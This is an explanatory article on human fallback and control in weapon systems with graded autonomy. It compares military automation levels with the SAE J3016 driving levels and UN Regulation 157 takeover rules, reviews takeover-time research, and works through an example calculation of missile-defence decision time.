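# Human fallback and control in weapon systems with graded autonomy

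## Weapon engagements, operators and degrees of automation

A weapon system with graded autonomy can carry out part or all of an attack without a person, and militaries, lawyers or engineers place it on a scale according to how much it carries out. Such scales include air-defence batteries, rapid-fire guns on warships, guided missiles and robotic sentry guns. Fallback is what happens, and who or what acts, when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. For cars, the engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels and assigns the fallback at each. But a person who takes over from a weapon may have only seconds to tell an incoming missile from a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

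Air defence crews have worked with heavy automation for decades. *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), a report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how crews in the gun era put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them. From the 1950s on, long-range bombers and expensive missiles ended this practice, and someone had to choose which unit would fire its one or two missiles at which target. Computers were used first to share data, then to recommend which weapon should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, introduced in the early 1980s, had decision logic in the weapon itself. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could engage on their own under human supervision, for attacks too fast for a person to answer.

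### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a target, from detection through identification and selection to firing and impact. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, divides their equipment into four parts: radars, a command module that processes radar data, launchers, and interceptors, which may be missiles or shells.

Commanders do much of their work before any of this equipment has a target. They decide where the battery stands, what it protects and in which zones it may fire. They also set the rules of engagement (the orders on when it may fire).

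Detection is almost entirely automated. A search radar picks up a contact and shows it on a display, and the operator has to notice it and judge whether the radar is working properly.

Tracking has also been automated. The command module computes and updates the contact's speed and trajectory. In the Second World War, gunners tracked aircraft by hand, holding them in their crosshairs while a device such as the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance the aircraft would cover before the shell arrived. Few people could track a supersonic missile this way.

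Identification is harder to automate. The command module compares the track with the approved engagement zones, which are based on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft that people have loaded into it. Some systems also send an electronic "identification, friend or foe" query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply. The operator weighs the result against the rules of engagement and any other information, perhaps from other radars in the network, and a more senior commander may confirm or overrule the judgement. Target discrimination, which means telling a lawful target from a friendly, civilian or protected one, can happen only at this stage. The reliability of the machine's label depends on the flight data, the friend-or-foe reply and the classification rules.

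If there are several threats, the next step is selection, in which the command module ranks them by parameters that people set beforehand. At the level above the single battery, commanders and their staff decide whether a fighter or a missile unit should engage a given target, partly to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. The AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, a command system that preceded Patriot, recommended such assignments, and its operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically.

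When a battery fires in manual mode (Patriot's near equivalent is "semi-automatic"), the operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches by itself once a track meets its parameters, and the operator can only stop it. The most important decision may therefore be the earlier one to switch to automatic mode, which an operator makes under a commander's orders before the particular target has appeared.

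The last step is assessment. The sensors show whether the target is still flying, and the operator and commander decide whether to fire again, hold fire or change mode. They may discover a wrong identification only at this point, after the battery has hit the aircraft, but the discovery can still keep them from firing on another by mistake.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for degrees of automation places a person in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in the use of force. Scharre and Horowitz define a person as in the loop if the machine performs a function and then stops until a person gives it input. The person is on the loop if the machine continues by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if it continues and nobody can intervene.

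The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, is an example of the first arrangement because its crew controls targeting manually. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles at close range, is an example of the second when it runs in automatic mode. A landmine is an example of the third. Scharre and Horowitz point out that its mechanism is about as simple as a toaster's, and in both cases the human is out of the loop once the device is active. The human's position therefore does not depend on how intelligent the machine is.

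These labels describe a mode of operation and a set of orders, and only loosely the weapon itself. Lord Astor of Hever told the UK Parliament in November 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release in British operations, even with Phalanx. By that account, the same gun has a person in the loop under British rules and on the loop wherever a crew lets it fire automatically.

Specialists also disagree about whether human approval of a target counts as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Meaning-less Human Control* adapts roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-step scale: people deliberate about a specific target, choose from a list, approve a target that a program has picked, veto such a target within a time limit, or play no part. The study classes approval, like the veto, as "on the loop". Under Scharre and Horowitz's test, approval is "in the loop" because the weapon stops and waits for it.

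According to the study, when an air-defence system runs at machine speed, the need for approval becomes in practice a time-limited veto. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the US delegation made the related point that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020). The formal difference between approval and veto still matters a good deal for fallback, because if the operator fails to respond, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one subject to veto does.

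### From ten levels to four functions

Scales finer than "in, on and out" are older than the debate over autonomous weapons. The most influential one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people steer remote vehicles and manipulators on the seabed and proposed ten levels of automation. In the wording that later authors adapted, the levels run roughly as follows.

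| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
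| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects this |
| 10 | Acts entirely alone and ignores the person |

Level 5 of the scale requires the operator's approval, while level 6 gives the operator only a veto, so moving up one level means that an operator who does not respond allows the action instead of preventing it. The numbering does not show that this change is larger than the one from level 2 to level 3.

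Hawley and colleagues, who apply the ten levels to air-defence crews, add Sheridan's distinction between sharing and trading control, which bears more directly on fallback. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of the job at the same time. They trade control when one hands the job to the other, as a Patriot operator does by switching from semi-automatic to automatic against a ballistic missile. Trading raises the question of when to hand over control and when to take it back, which the ten levels don't answer because they describe only who does what during normal operation.

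Sheridan and Verplank wanted their list of automation levels to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they never meant the list as guidance for design. He remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

That same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which split the single scale of automation into four. A system gathers information, analyses it, decides on an action and carries it out, and designers can automate each function to a different degree. An air-defence battery in manual mode would score high on the first two functions and much lower on the decision to fire. In automatic mode only the scores for deciding and acting change, so it is clear which human check has been removed.

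The three also argued for keeping people active in the process even at some cost in performance. They thought the degree of automation for a function should depend on how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it affects the operator's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skill. Several of these factors concern the operator, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal them.

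A single number for a weapon's autonomy does not show which of its functions are automated. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun targets autonomously, using motion detectors, but does not move or fire by itself. Precision-guided munitions fly and detonate autonomously, and some also navigate autonomously, but a person chooses the target.

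A single overall autonomy grade would put both the SGR-1 and the guided bomb somewhere in the middle, but it would not show that they go wrong in different places and need different human checks. If the SGR-1's detectors select a farmer as a target, the person at the trigger is the safeguard and needs a good enough picture to see the mistake. If somebody assigns a guided bomb to the wrong building, the automation will deliver it there accurately, so the people who chose the building have to catch the error.

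Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to single ladders for another reason. They imply that every gain in automation reduces the person's control, an assumption Shneiderman also finds in the driving levels. Shneiderman argues that a good design can offer plenty of both, as a modern camera does by handling focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. But Shneiderman accepts the trade-off for devices that must act too fast for human intervention, such as airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, and asks for careful design, extensive testing and monitoring instead.

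### The Defense Science Board's objection

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the basis for a development roadmap in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and urged the department to drop them. The board thought the department was using too little autonomy, partly because talk of moving up the levels towards full autonomy added to commanders' fears of machines that no one could control.

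It gave two reasons for the verdict. First, planners had misread Sheridan's levels. The levels describe how a person and a computer are interacting at a given moment, but the military services had turned them into milestones of rising difficulty, as though a vehicle would reach level 6 and stay there for a whole mission. Second, a mission consists of many functions that change as it goes on and often run at the same time, each with its own division of labour, so a system can be at several levels at once.

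In the board's view, the practical harm was that developers built machine functions and neglected how machine and crew would work together. The resulting systems were brittle, performing well in the situations their designers had modelled but badly in others, and extra staff had to fill the gaps. The board said that more autonomous platforms had brought new kinds of failure, and it included friendly-fire deaths among the effects.

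Instead of using levels, it recommended that designers state explicitly which mental tasks the person does and which the computer does, and that they examine this division in three ways. The first is across the chain of command, from the vehicle operator through the team leader to the mission commander, because automation that relieves one of them may burden another. The second is over the course of the mission, because the right division at launch may be wrong once the situation changes. The third is against five trade-offs, such as between best performance in expected conditions and resilience in unexpected ones, or between following a plan efficiently and noticing that it is no longer valid.

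The board used drones as its example of a trade-off that nobody had addressed in advance. Planners had expected 20 orbits (standing patrols over an area), but demand grew to 85 around the clock. It became common for 170 people to support a single drone combat air patrol.

The board was writing for programme managers, and a bad tool for designing a system could still be a passable one for regulating it. A rule needs categories that officials can apply, and "examine the allocation from three sides" is not one. The board's reassurance to commanders that humans supervise all systems to some degree also has little regulatory value, because even a crew with three seconds to veto a launch is supervising to some degree. The board's demand to write down who does what in each phase, including the phase in which something has gone wrong, does apply to regulation.

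Assigning a person to that phase doesn't make them able to act in it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already warned that automating industrial plants may expand the problems with human operators rather than remove them. The paper examines several arrangements, including the "classic" one of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Hawley and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in air defence, where designers automate whatever they can and keep the human as a "subsystem of last resort", with a few leftover tasks that don't form a coherent job. An operator in that position has trouble understanding what the system is doing, and cannot usefully step in without that understanding. They add that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

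A level of autonomy is therefore useful for governing weapons only if readers can learn from it who acts when the machine is wrong and whether that person is able to do so.

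## How the driving standard decides who takes over

SAE International, an engineering body, specifies in its J3016 standard who takes over from a car's automation. Where the fallback is a person, SAE mostly assumes that they will be able to do the job.

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014, taking most of the levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth. SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

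### The terms

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time.

Monitoring and responding together make up object and event detection and response. Whoever has this job must detect, recognise and classify what is on the road, prepare a response and carry it out. The closest equivalent in an air-defence engagement is detecting and identifying a contact.

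The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day or area. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions have to hold at once, so a motorway system designed for dry weather is outside its domain on a wet motorway.

When the system fails or leaves this domain, a person who performs the fallback can either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A driving system that performs the fallback can only bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane.

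SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can do one may not be able to do the other. For example, a system may drive on a motorway for hours without help and still be unable to respond if its radar fails.

### Six levels, sorted by the human's duty

| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Within what limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
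| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Limited domain |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited domain |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any road and conditions a typical driver could manage |

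At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it throughout and step in without being prompted. At Level 3 the person, called the fallback-ready user, may look away from the road but must be qualified, able to drive and ready to respond to a request to intervene. They must also react to failures that anyone in the seat would notice, such as a burst tyre, even if no request comes. At Level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep. The car may prompt them to resume driving before the motorway ends, but if they ignore the prompt, it reaches a minimal risk condition on its own.

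A system's level depends on whether the driver must supervise it, not on how well it drives. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive through a city from the start of a trip to its destination. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes classes it as Level 2 because the driver must supervise. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 did far less driving. It worked only on motorways with physically separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, but it was Level 3 because its user could attend to something else.

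SAE International states that the level numbers are labels and do not rank systems by merit or sophistication. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. This disclaimer addresses one of the Defense Science Board's complaints about autonomy levels in the military, that planners had turned them into milestones. The standard also addresses part of another complaint by assigning the level to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 4 while it parks itself.

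The duty also stays the same when the person neglects it. Under J3016, someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a car driving at Level 3 is still its fallback-ready user. The level records what the designer expects the person to do and doesn't show whether they are doing it.

A Level 3 system has to hand over the driving as soon as its user asks, since the user may have noticed a fault that the system cannot detect. A Level 4 system may delay the handover. SAE's example is a car in a high-speed convoy of closely spaced vehicles, which leaves the convoy before handing over because a human driver might not be able to hold the gap.

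### A Level 3 car reaches roadworks

J3016 gives almost no numbers for this. A Level 3 system must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to intervene, and the request must leave the user enough time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the United Nations' approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, gives exact figures. These systems drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The timings here come from the text in force since January 2023, which calls a request to intervene a "transition demand".

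Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, while the person behind the wheel watches a film on the dashboard screen. The car must keep checking that this person is available. It must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it has not, it starts a warning, and no more than 15 seconds later it must issue a request to intervene. It must also issue this request if the person unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

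The car now detects roadworks that it isn't designed to drive through. The regulation lists road construction among "unplanned" events, so the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the roadworks. If the roadworks had been known about when the journey began, they would count as a planned event, and the car would have to issue the request early enough to stop before the site even if nobody responded.

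The sequence then runs as follows.

- **At 0 seconds** the film stops. A visual signal appears, together with a sound, a vibration or both. The car goes on driving and may slow down, but it may not normally stop yet.
- **By 4 seconds** the warning must have become more insistent, and it must now include something the person can feel.
- **From 10 seconds** the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person has still not taken over. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

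The person can take over at any point, including while the car is braking. One way is to take hold of the steering wheel while the system confirms that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors.

At a constant 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. If nobody responds to the request, the car therefore travels roughly half a kilometre before it stops, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's original version. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that it can reach a hard shoulder or another safer place to stop. If it can't reach one, it stops in its lane. The system then switches off, and nobody can reactivate it until the engine is restarted.

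If the car has a severe failure, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, without waiting the ten seconds. If a works lorry pulls out in front of it, the car has to deal with the lorry itself. The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. In that case the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving where appropriate, whether or not a request is under way. If the person tries to switch the system off during the manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. Afterwards the system carries on driving.

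So under the regulation, the person handles problems that can wait ten seconds, and the machine handles faster ones. The operator of an air-defence battery may instead have to handle the urgent problems, with only a few seconds to make a judgement during an otherwise quiet shift.

### What J3016 leaves open

J3016 only classifies driving automation systems. SAE International writes that the document "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", and that its levels are technical rather than legal. A car that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback can be classified as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but J3016 gives no basis for calling it "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

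The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it constantly, because the level describes the intended product. For a buyer or regulator, the level is therefore the manufacturer's statement of who is supposed to do what.

The largest gap is that, under J3016 alone, a maker could sell a Level 3 car with no backup if the user fails to respond. SAE notes that such a car "may have" a way of stopping in its lane, which it calls a failure mitigation strategy. It counts this strategy as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system, and places it outside the taxonomy. Regulation 157 closes the gap by making the stop compulsory.

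That leaves little difference between Level 3 and Level 4. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes a clearer distinction between the two as the main change in the 2021 edition. Yet a car approved under Regulation 157 stops by itself if its user is asleep, and so does a Level 4 car. The main remaining difference is that the user of the Regulation 157 car has a duty to be ready to take over. Falling asleep breaches that duty, which may matter a great deal to a court, while a Level 4 user who falls asleep has done nothing wrong.

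SAE's drafters also avoided the word "control" when describing what people and systems do, because they thought it had too many technical, legal and popular meanings. They preferred to state who performs which part of the driving task. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about what "control" means.

### The dispute over Level 3

Critics of Level 3 object that it depends on a person whom it allows to stop paying attention. As the system gets better at driving, requests to take over become rarer, and the person may be less attentive when one comes. The requests also come when the car can't handle a situation, so the person has to deal with difficult moments without the routine driving that would have been preparation for them. Bainbridge described much the same arrangement in industrial plants in 1983. Market analysts at TechInsights, writing about BMW's system in *BMW's L3 Retreat*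 (2026), judged that the handover problem had been "managed rather than solved".

J3016 answers critics of Level 3 by distinguishing monitoring from being receptive. A person can hear a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been watching it. In the same way, a Level 3 user does not have to watch the road, but must be in a state in which a request to take over will reliably get their attention. On this view, the critics assume more vigilance than Level 3 requires.

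The fire alarm analogy works for noticing the request to take over, but less well for what comes next. People who hear a fire alarm can follow marked exits without knowing where the fire is, whereas a driver who looks up from a film has to work out which lanes are closed, who is alongside and how fast everything is moving. SAE International stipulates that the request comes in sufficient time for an appropriate response, but this assumes that drivers can be given enough time, which the critics doubt.

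Regulation 157 gives defenders a better argument, because a car approved under it does not rely on the person alone. The car checks that someone is in the seat and awake, makes its warning harder to ignore, handles sudden dangers itself and stops if nobody responds. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* went further and presented Level 3 as improving safety as well as comfort.

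These measures deal well with a driver who does not respond, but less well with one who responds quickly and badly. The check at takeover can confirm that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, but a driver can pass it with a glance, before understanding the scene. Once the driver has taken over, the automatic stop is no longer there as a backup. The stop also carries risks, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle even with its hazard lights on.

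### Level 3 in 2026

The two best-known Level 3 systems left the market in 2026. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, brought it to the United States in late 2023 and later won German approval for speeds up to 95 km/h. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that the company had scrapped it for the time being. BMW had sold Personal Pilot L3 as a €6,000 option since March 2024 and dropped it from the revised 7 Series in the spring. The car maker Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

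The companies gave mostly commercial reasons. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, heise reports, and its head of development said in March that Level 3 was not yet profitable. For Mercedes, TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. These withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that people cannot handle the handover. A late or missing response does least harm in slow traffic on a separated motorway, but the withdrawals suggest that few buyers would pay €6,000 for a system that works only there.

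Both German makers have turned to more capable systems that the driver must supervise, which the industry often calls "Level 2+". J3016 has no such level, and SAE rejects fractional or qualified levels because they make it unclear who is responsible for what.

Other companies still plan to offer Level 3 or similar systems. Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

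The rules have moved in the opposite direction from the German market. Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum went beyond it by adopting the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must make a structured safety case and run a safety management system. A Council of the EU document lists amendments to Regulation 157 on the agenda of the same session. Regulators can now approve cars that need no fallback-ready user, while the leading makers of cars that do need one have stopped selling them.

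### Four conditions for a workable fallback

The driving scheme, taken as J3016 and Regulation 157 together, works only if four things are true.

1. **The system detects its own limits.** SAE expects every Level 3 and Level 4 feature to monitor its operational design domain and to refuse to operate outside it. Regulation 157 adds continuous self-checks for failures and for the range of the sensors. Some judgement goes into this: in one of SAE's examples a car drives on through a short stretch of faded lane markings and issues a request only when a longer one follows.
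2. **The warning comes in time.** The car has to detect the problem far enough ahead for the person to respond, or for itself to stop. Under Regulation 157 the maker must therefore derive a system's top speed from how far forward its sensors reach.
3. **There is a capable person to warn.** They must be present, awake, qualified and within reach of the controls. J3016 also allows for a remote fallback-ready user, who would then need a working link to the vehicle and a good enough picture of the road.
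4. **There is a safe state if nobody answers.** For a car this is a standstill, preferably out of the traffic.

The fourth condition makes up for a failure of the third, since the car stops if the person is asleep. It also helps when a warning comes too late for a person to respond but early enough for the car to brake. It does not make up for a failure of the first. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, the car does not issue a request or start a manoeuvre, because the software has detected no problem.

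Errors that the system does not detect are the difficult case for weapons. An air-defence battery that has lost its radar can report a fault, much as a car can. But if it classifies a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, it may be working as designed, with every self-check passed, and its display will show the operator a target.

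## Takeover time compared with engagement time

An operator whose display labels a friendly aircraft as a missile can catch the mistake only if there is time to investigate. Researchers have spent more than a decade measuring takeover time, the time a person needs to take control, in drivers of automated cars, mostly in simulators. For weapons, a few speeds and distances are enough for a rough estimate of decision time, the time the operator has available. A takeover can work only if decision time is clearly longer than takeover time.

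### Drivers with five or seven seconds' warning

Many later researchers took their standard seven-second warning from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The team put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator and let the car drive itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. To draw the drivers' attention away from the road, the researchers told them that the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside and exposed a crash that blocked the lane. At that moment the car sounded a tone and lit an icon, giving half the drivers five seconds before they would reach the crash and the other half seven. Another group drove the same road by hand and received no warning.

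With five seconds' warning, drivers who braked first took 2.06 seconds on average to brake deliberately, and the first deliberate steering came after an average of 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds' warning, these averages rose to 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. On average, drivers therefore took at least one second longer to act when they had two more seconds of warning.

The manoeuvres were rough in both groups. Peak acceleration, a measure of how violently the car braked or swerved, averaged 6.8 m/s² after the five-second warning and 5.7 m/s² after the seven-second one, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for people driving by hand in the matching situations. Only a minority of the drivers who took over looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and they could have hit another car if the researchers had not left the middle lane empty. Three drivers in the five-second group came to an unnecessary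 stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

In one comparison that bears directly on weapons, drivers who took over from automation with seven seconds' warning had more time left for the manoeuvre than manual drivers who saw the crash five seconds ahead, yet they handled the car more violently. The manual drivers already knew what was around them, and two extra seconds did not make up for lacking that knowledge. There were only 28 usable takeovers, one manual condition had just five people, and the drivers were mostly young. The difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups was not statistically significant, but the difference between automated and manual driving was.

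### How much takeover times vary

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers' times varied more than these averages, and they varied most in the conditions with slow averages.

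Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner when the signal included a sound or a vibration than when it was purely visual. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. That matters for any fallback that people rarely perform, because a real request may be their first in months.

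Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. The longest average takeover time in the pooled studies came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish between what drivers can do and what they are motivated to do.

The same caution applies to the widest range in the literature. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulated car either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and were asked to take over when nothing was wrong. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The upper figure shows how slow an unhurried person can be, not how long somebody would take to avoid a crash. Stanton advised designers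 to allow for the whole range and not just the average.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to act. When the reviewers subtracted takeover times from the recommended warnings, they found that drivers had another 6 seconds on average to deal with the situation. The total is a little under the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157. The reviewers warn that takeover times have a long tail of slow responders, so a warning that suits the average driver is too short for a fair number of people. They also advise against very long warnings, because drivers may take them for false alarms.

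An experiment by the same three researchers suggests a similar margin. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) put 57 drivers through nine takeovers each at 100 km/h, always with seven seconds' warning. Nobody crashed, and performance was best when five or six seconds remained after the driver had taken control. But because every warning lasted seven seconds, a driver had six left only by taking control within one. Those who reacted quickly may have been more alert or have met lighter traffic. The result doesn't establish that a slow driver would do as well with a longer warning, though most drivers said they wanted more than seven seconds.

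Cars on the road sometimes give much less notice than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations beyond what their systems could handle. When the cars drifted out of their lane, the takeover request came only about half a second beforehand, less than the shortest average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues pooled.

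### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input. In a study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from their task after about half a second and had their hands on the wheel after about one and a half seconds. On average they first checked a mirror after about three seconds, and many had begun to brake by then.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long people take to understand a traffic scene when they don't have to drive. They showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, with four or six other cars. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately with longer viewing, but this improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and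 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

The figure for speeds probably overstates the difficulty of a real takeover. No car in the clips was more than 2.5 m/s faster or slower than the viewer's, and drivers can usually stay safe without noticing such small differences. Participants also had to remember the scene and reproduce it, which is harder than reacting to it. The figure for the layout is more convincing because a different kind of experiment gave a similar result. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a place where a pedestrian might be hidden. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

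A person can have their hands on the controls in about two seconds and still need another five or more to understand the situation. Measurements of reaction speed may miss this gap completely. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared two distractions, entertainment videos and a work task of reading news and sending messages. The drivers' eye movements before the takeover request differed between the two tasks, but the time they took to press the takeover button did not. The differences were small, and neither task involved watching the road, so the study is only modest evidence that measurements of reaction speed can miss the gap.

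In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 volunteers who had slept little nap in a simulated self-driving car, then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. After waking from the deeper stages of sleep, drivers made more errors than when they had been awake, although they did not take significantly longer to take over. Their hearts were beating faster while their brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep. The researchers also cite a 2011 Air Canada flight on which a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap. Seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after waking before returning to duty.

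Air-defence operators are trained and normally sit facing their displays, so they may well press the right button sooner than a driver with a tablet. The time drivers take to understand the scene is the more useful figure to apply to weapon systems.

### How to calculate decision time

Take a ship whose crew wants to destroy an incoming missile before it gets closer than a certain distance, the intercept range. Their own interceptor needs time to fly out to that point, and the attacking missile keeps approaching in the meantime. The crew therefore has to launch while the attacker is still farther out:

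**Latest launch range = intercept range × (1 + target speed ÷ interceptor speed)**

If the two missiles are equally fast, they cover equal distances before they meet, so the latest launch range is twice the intercept range. The latest launch range is shorter if the attacking missile is slower than the interceptor.

The attacker takes a certain time to fly from the point where the radar detects it to the latest launch range. Part of that time goes to the equipment, which has to establish a track and then prepare and fire the interceptor. The rest is available for a person's judgement:

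**Decision time = (detection range − latest launch range) ÷ target speed − tracking and reaction time**

In a hypothetical example, a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea, and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres to stay hidden behind the curve of the Earth. The distance at which the radar can see the missile, in kilometres, is approximately 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, so 4.12 × (√20 + √5) gives about 27.6 km. The crew wants to intercept the missile at 5 km with an interceptor that flies at 900 m/s, and the equipment needs 10 seconds for tracking and reaction.

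| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 27.6 km | 27.6 km |
| Latest launch range | 6.7 km | 10 km |
| Flight time between the two | 70 s | 20 s |
| Tracking and reaction | 10 s | 10 s |
| Decision time | about 60 s | about 10 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a sixth, because it covers the distance sooner, the crew has to launch while the missile is farther away, and the equipment still takes 10 seconds.

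If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one person has to judge them in turn, that person has about 15 seconds for each. With four of the faster missiles, the time falls to about 2.5 seconds each, which is roughly how long drivers take to touch the brake.

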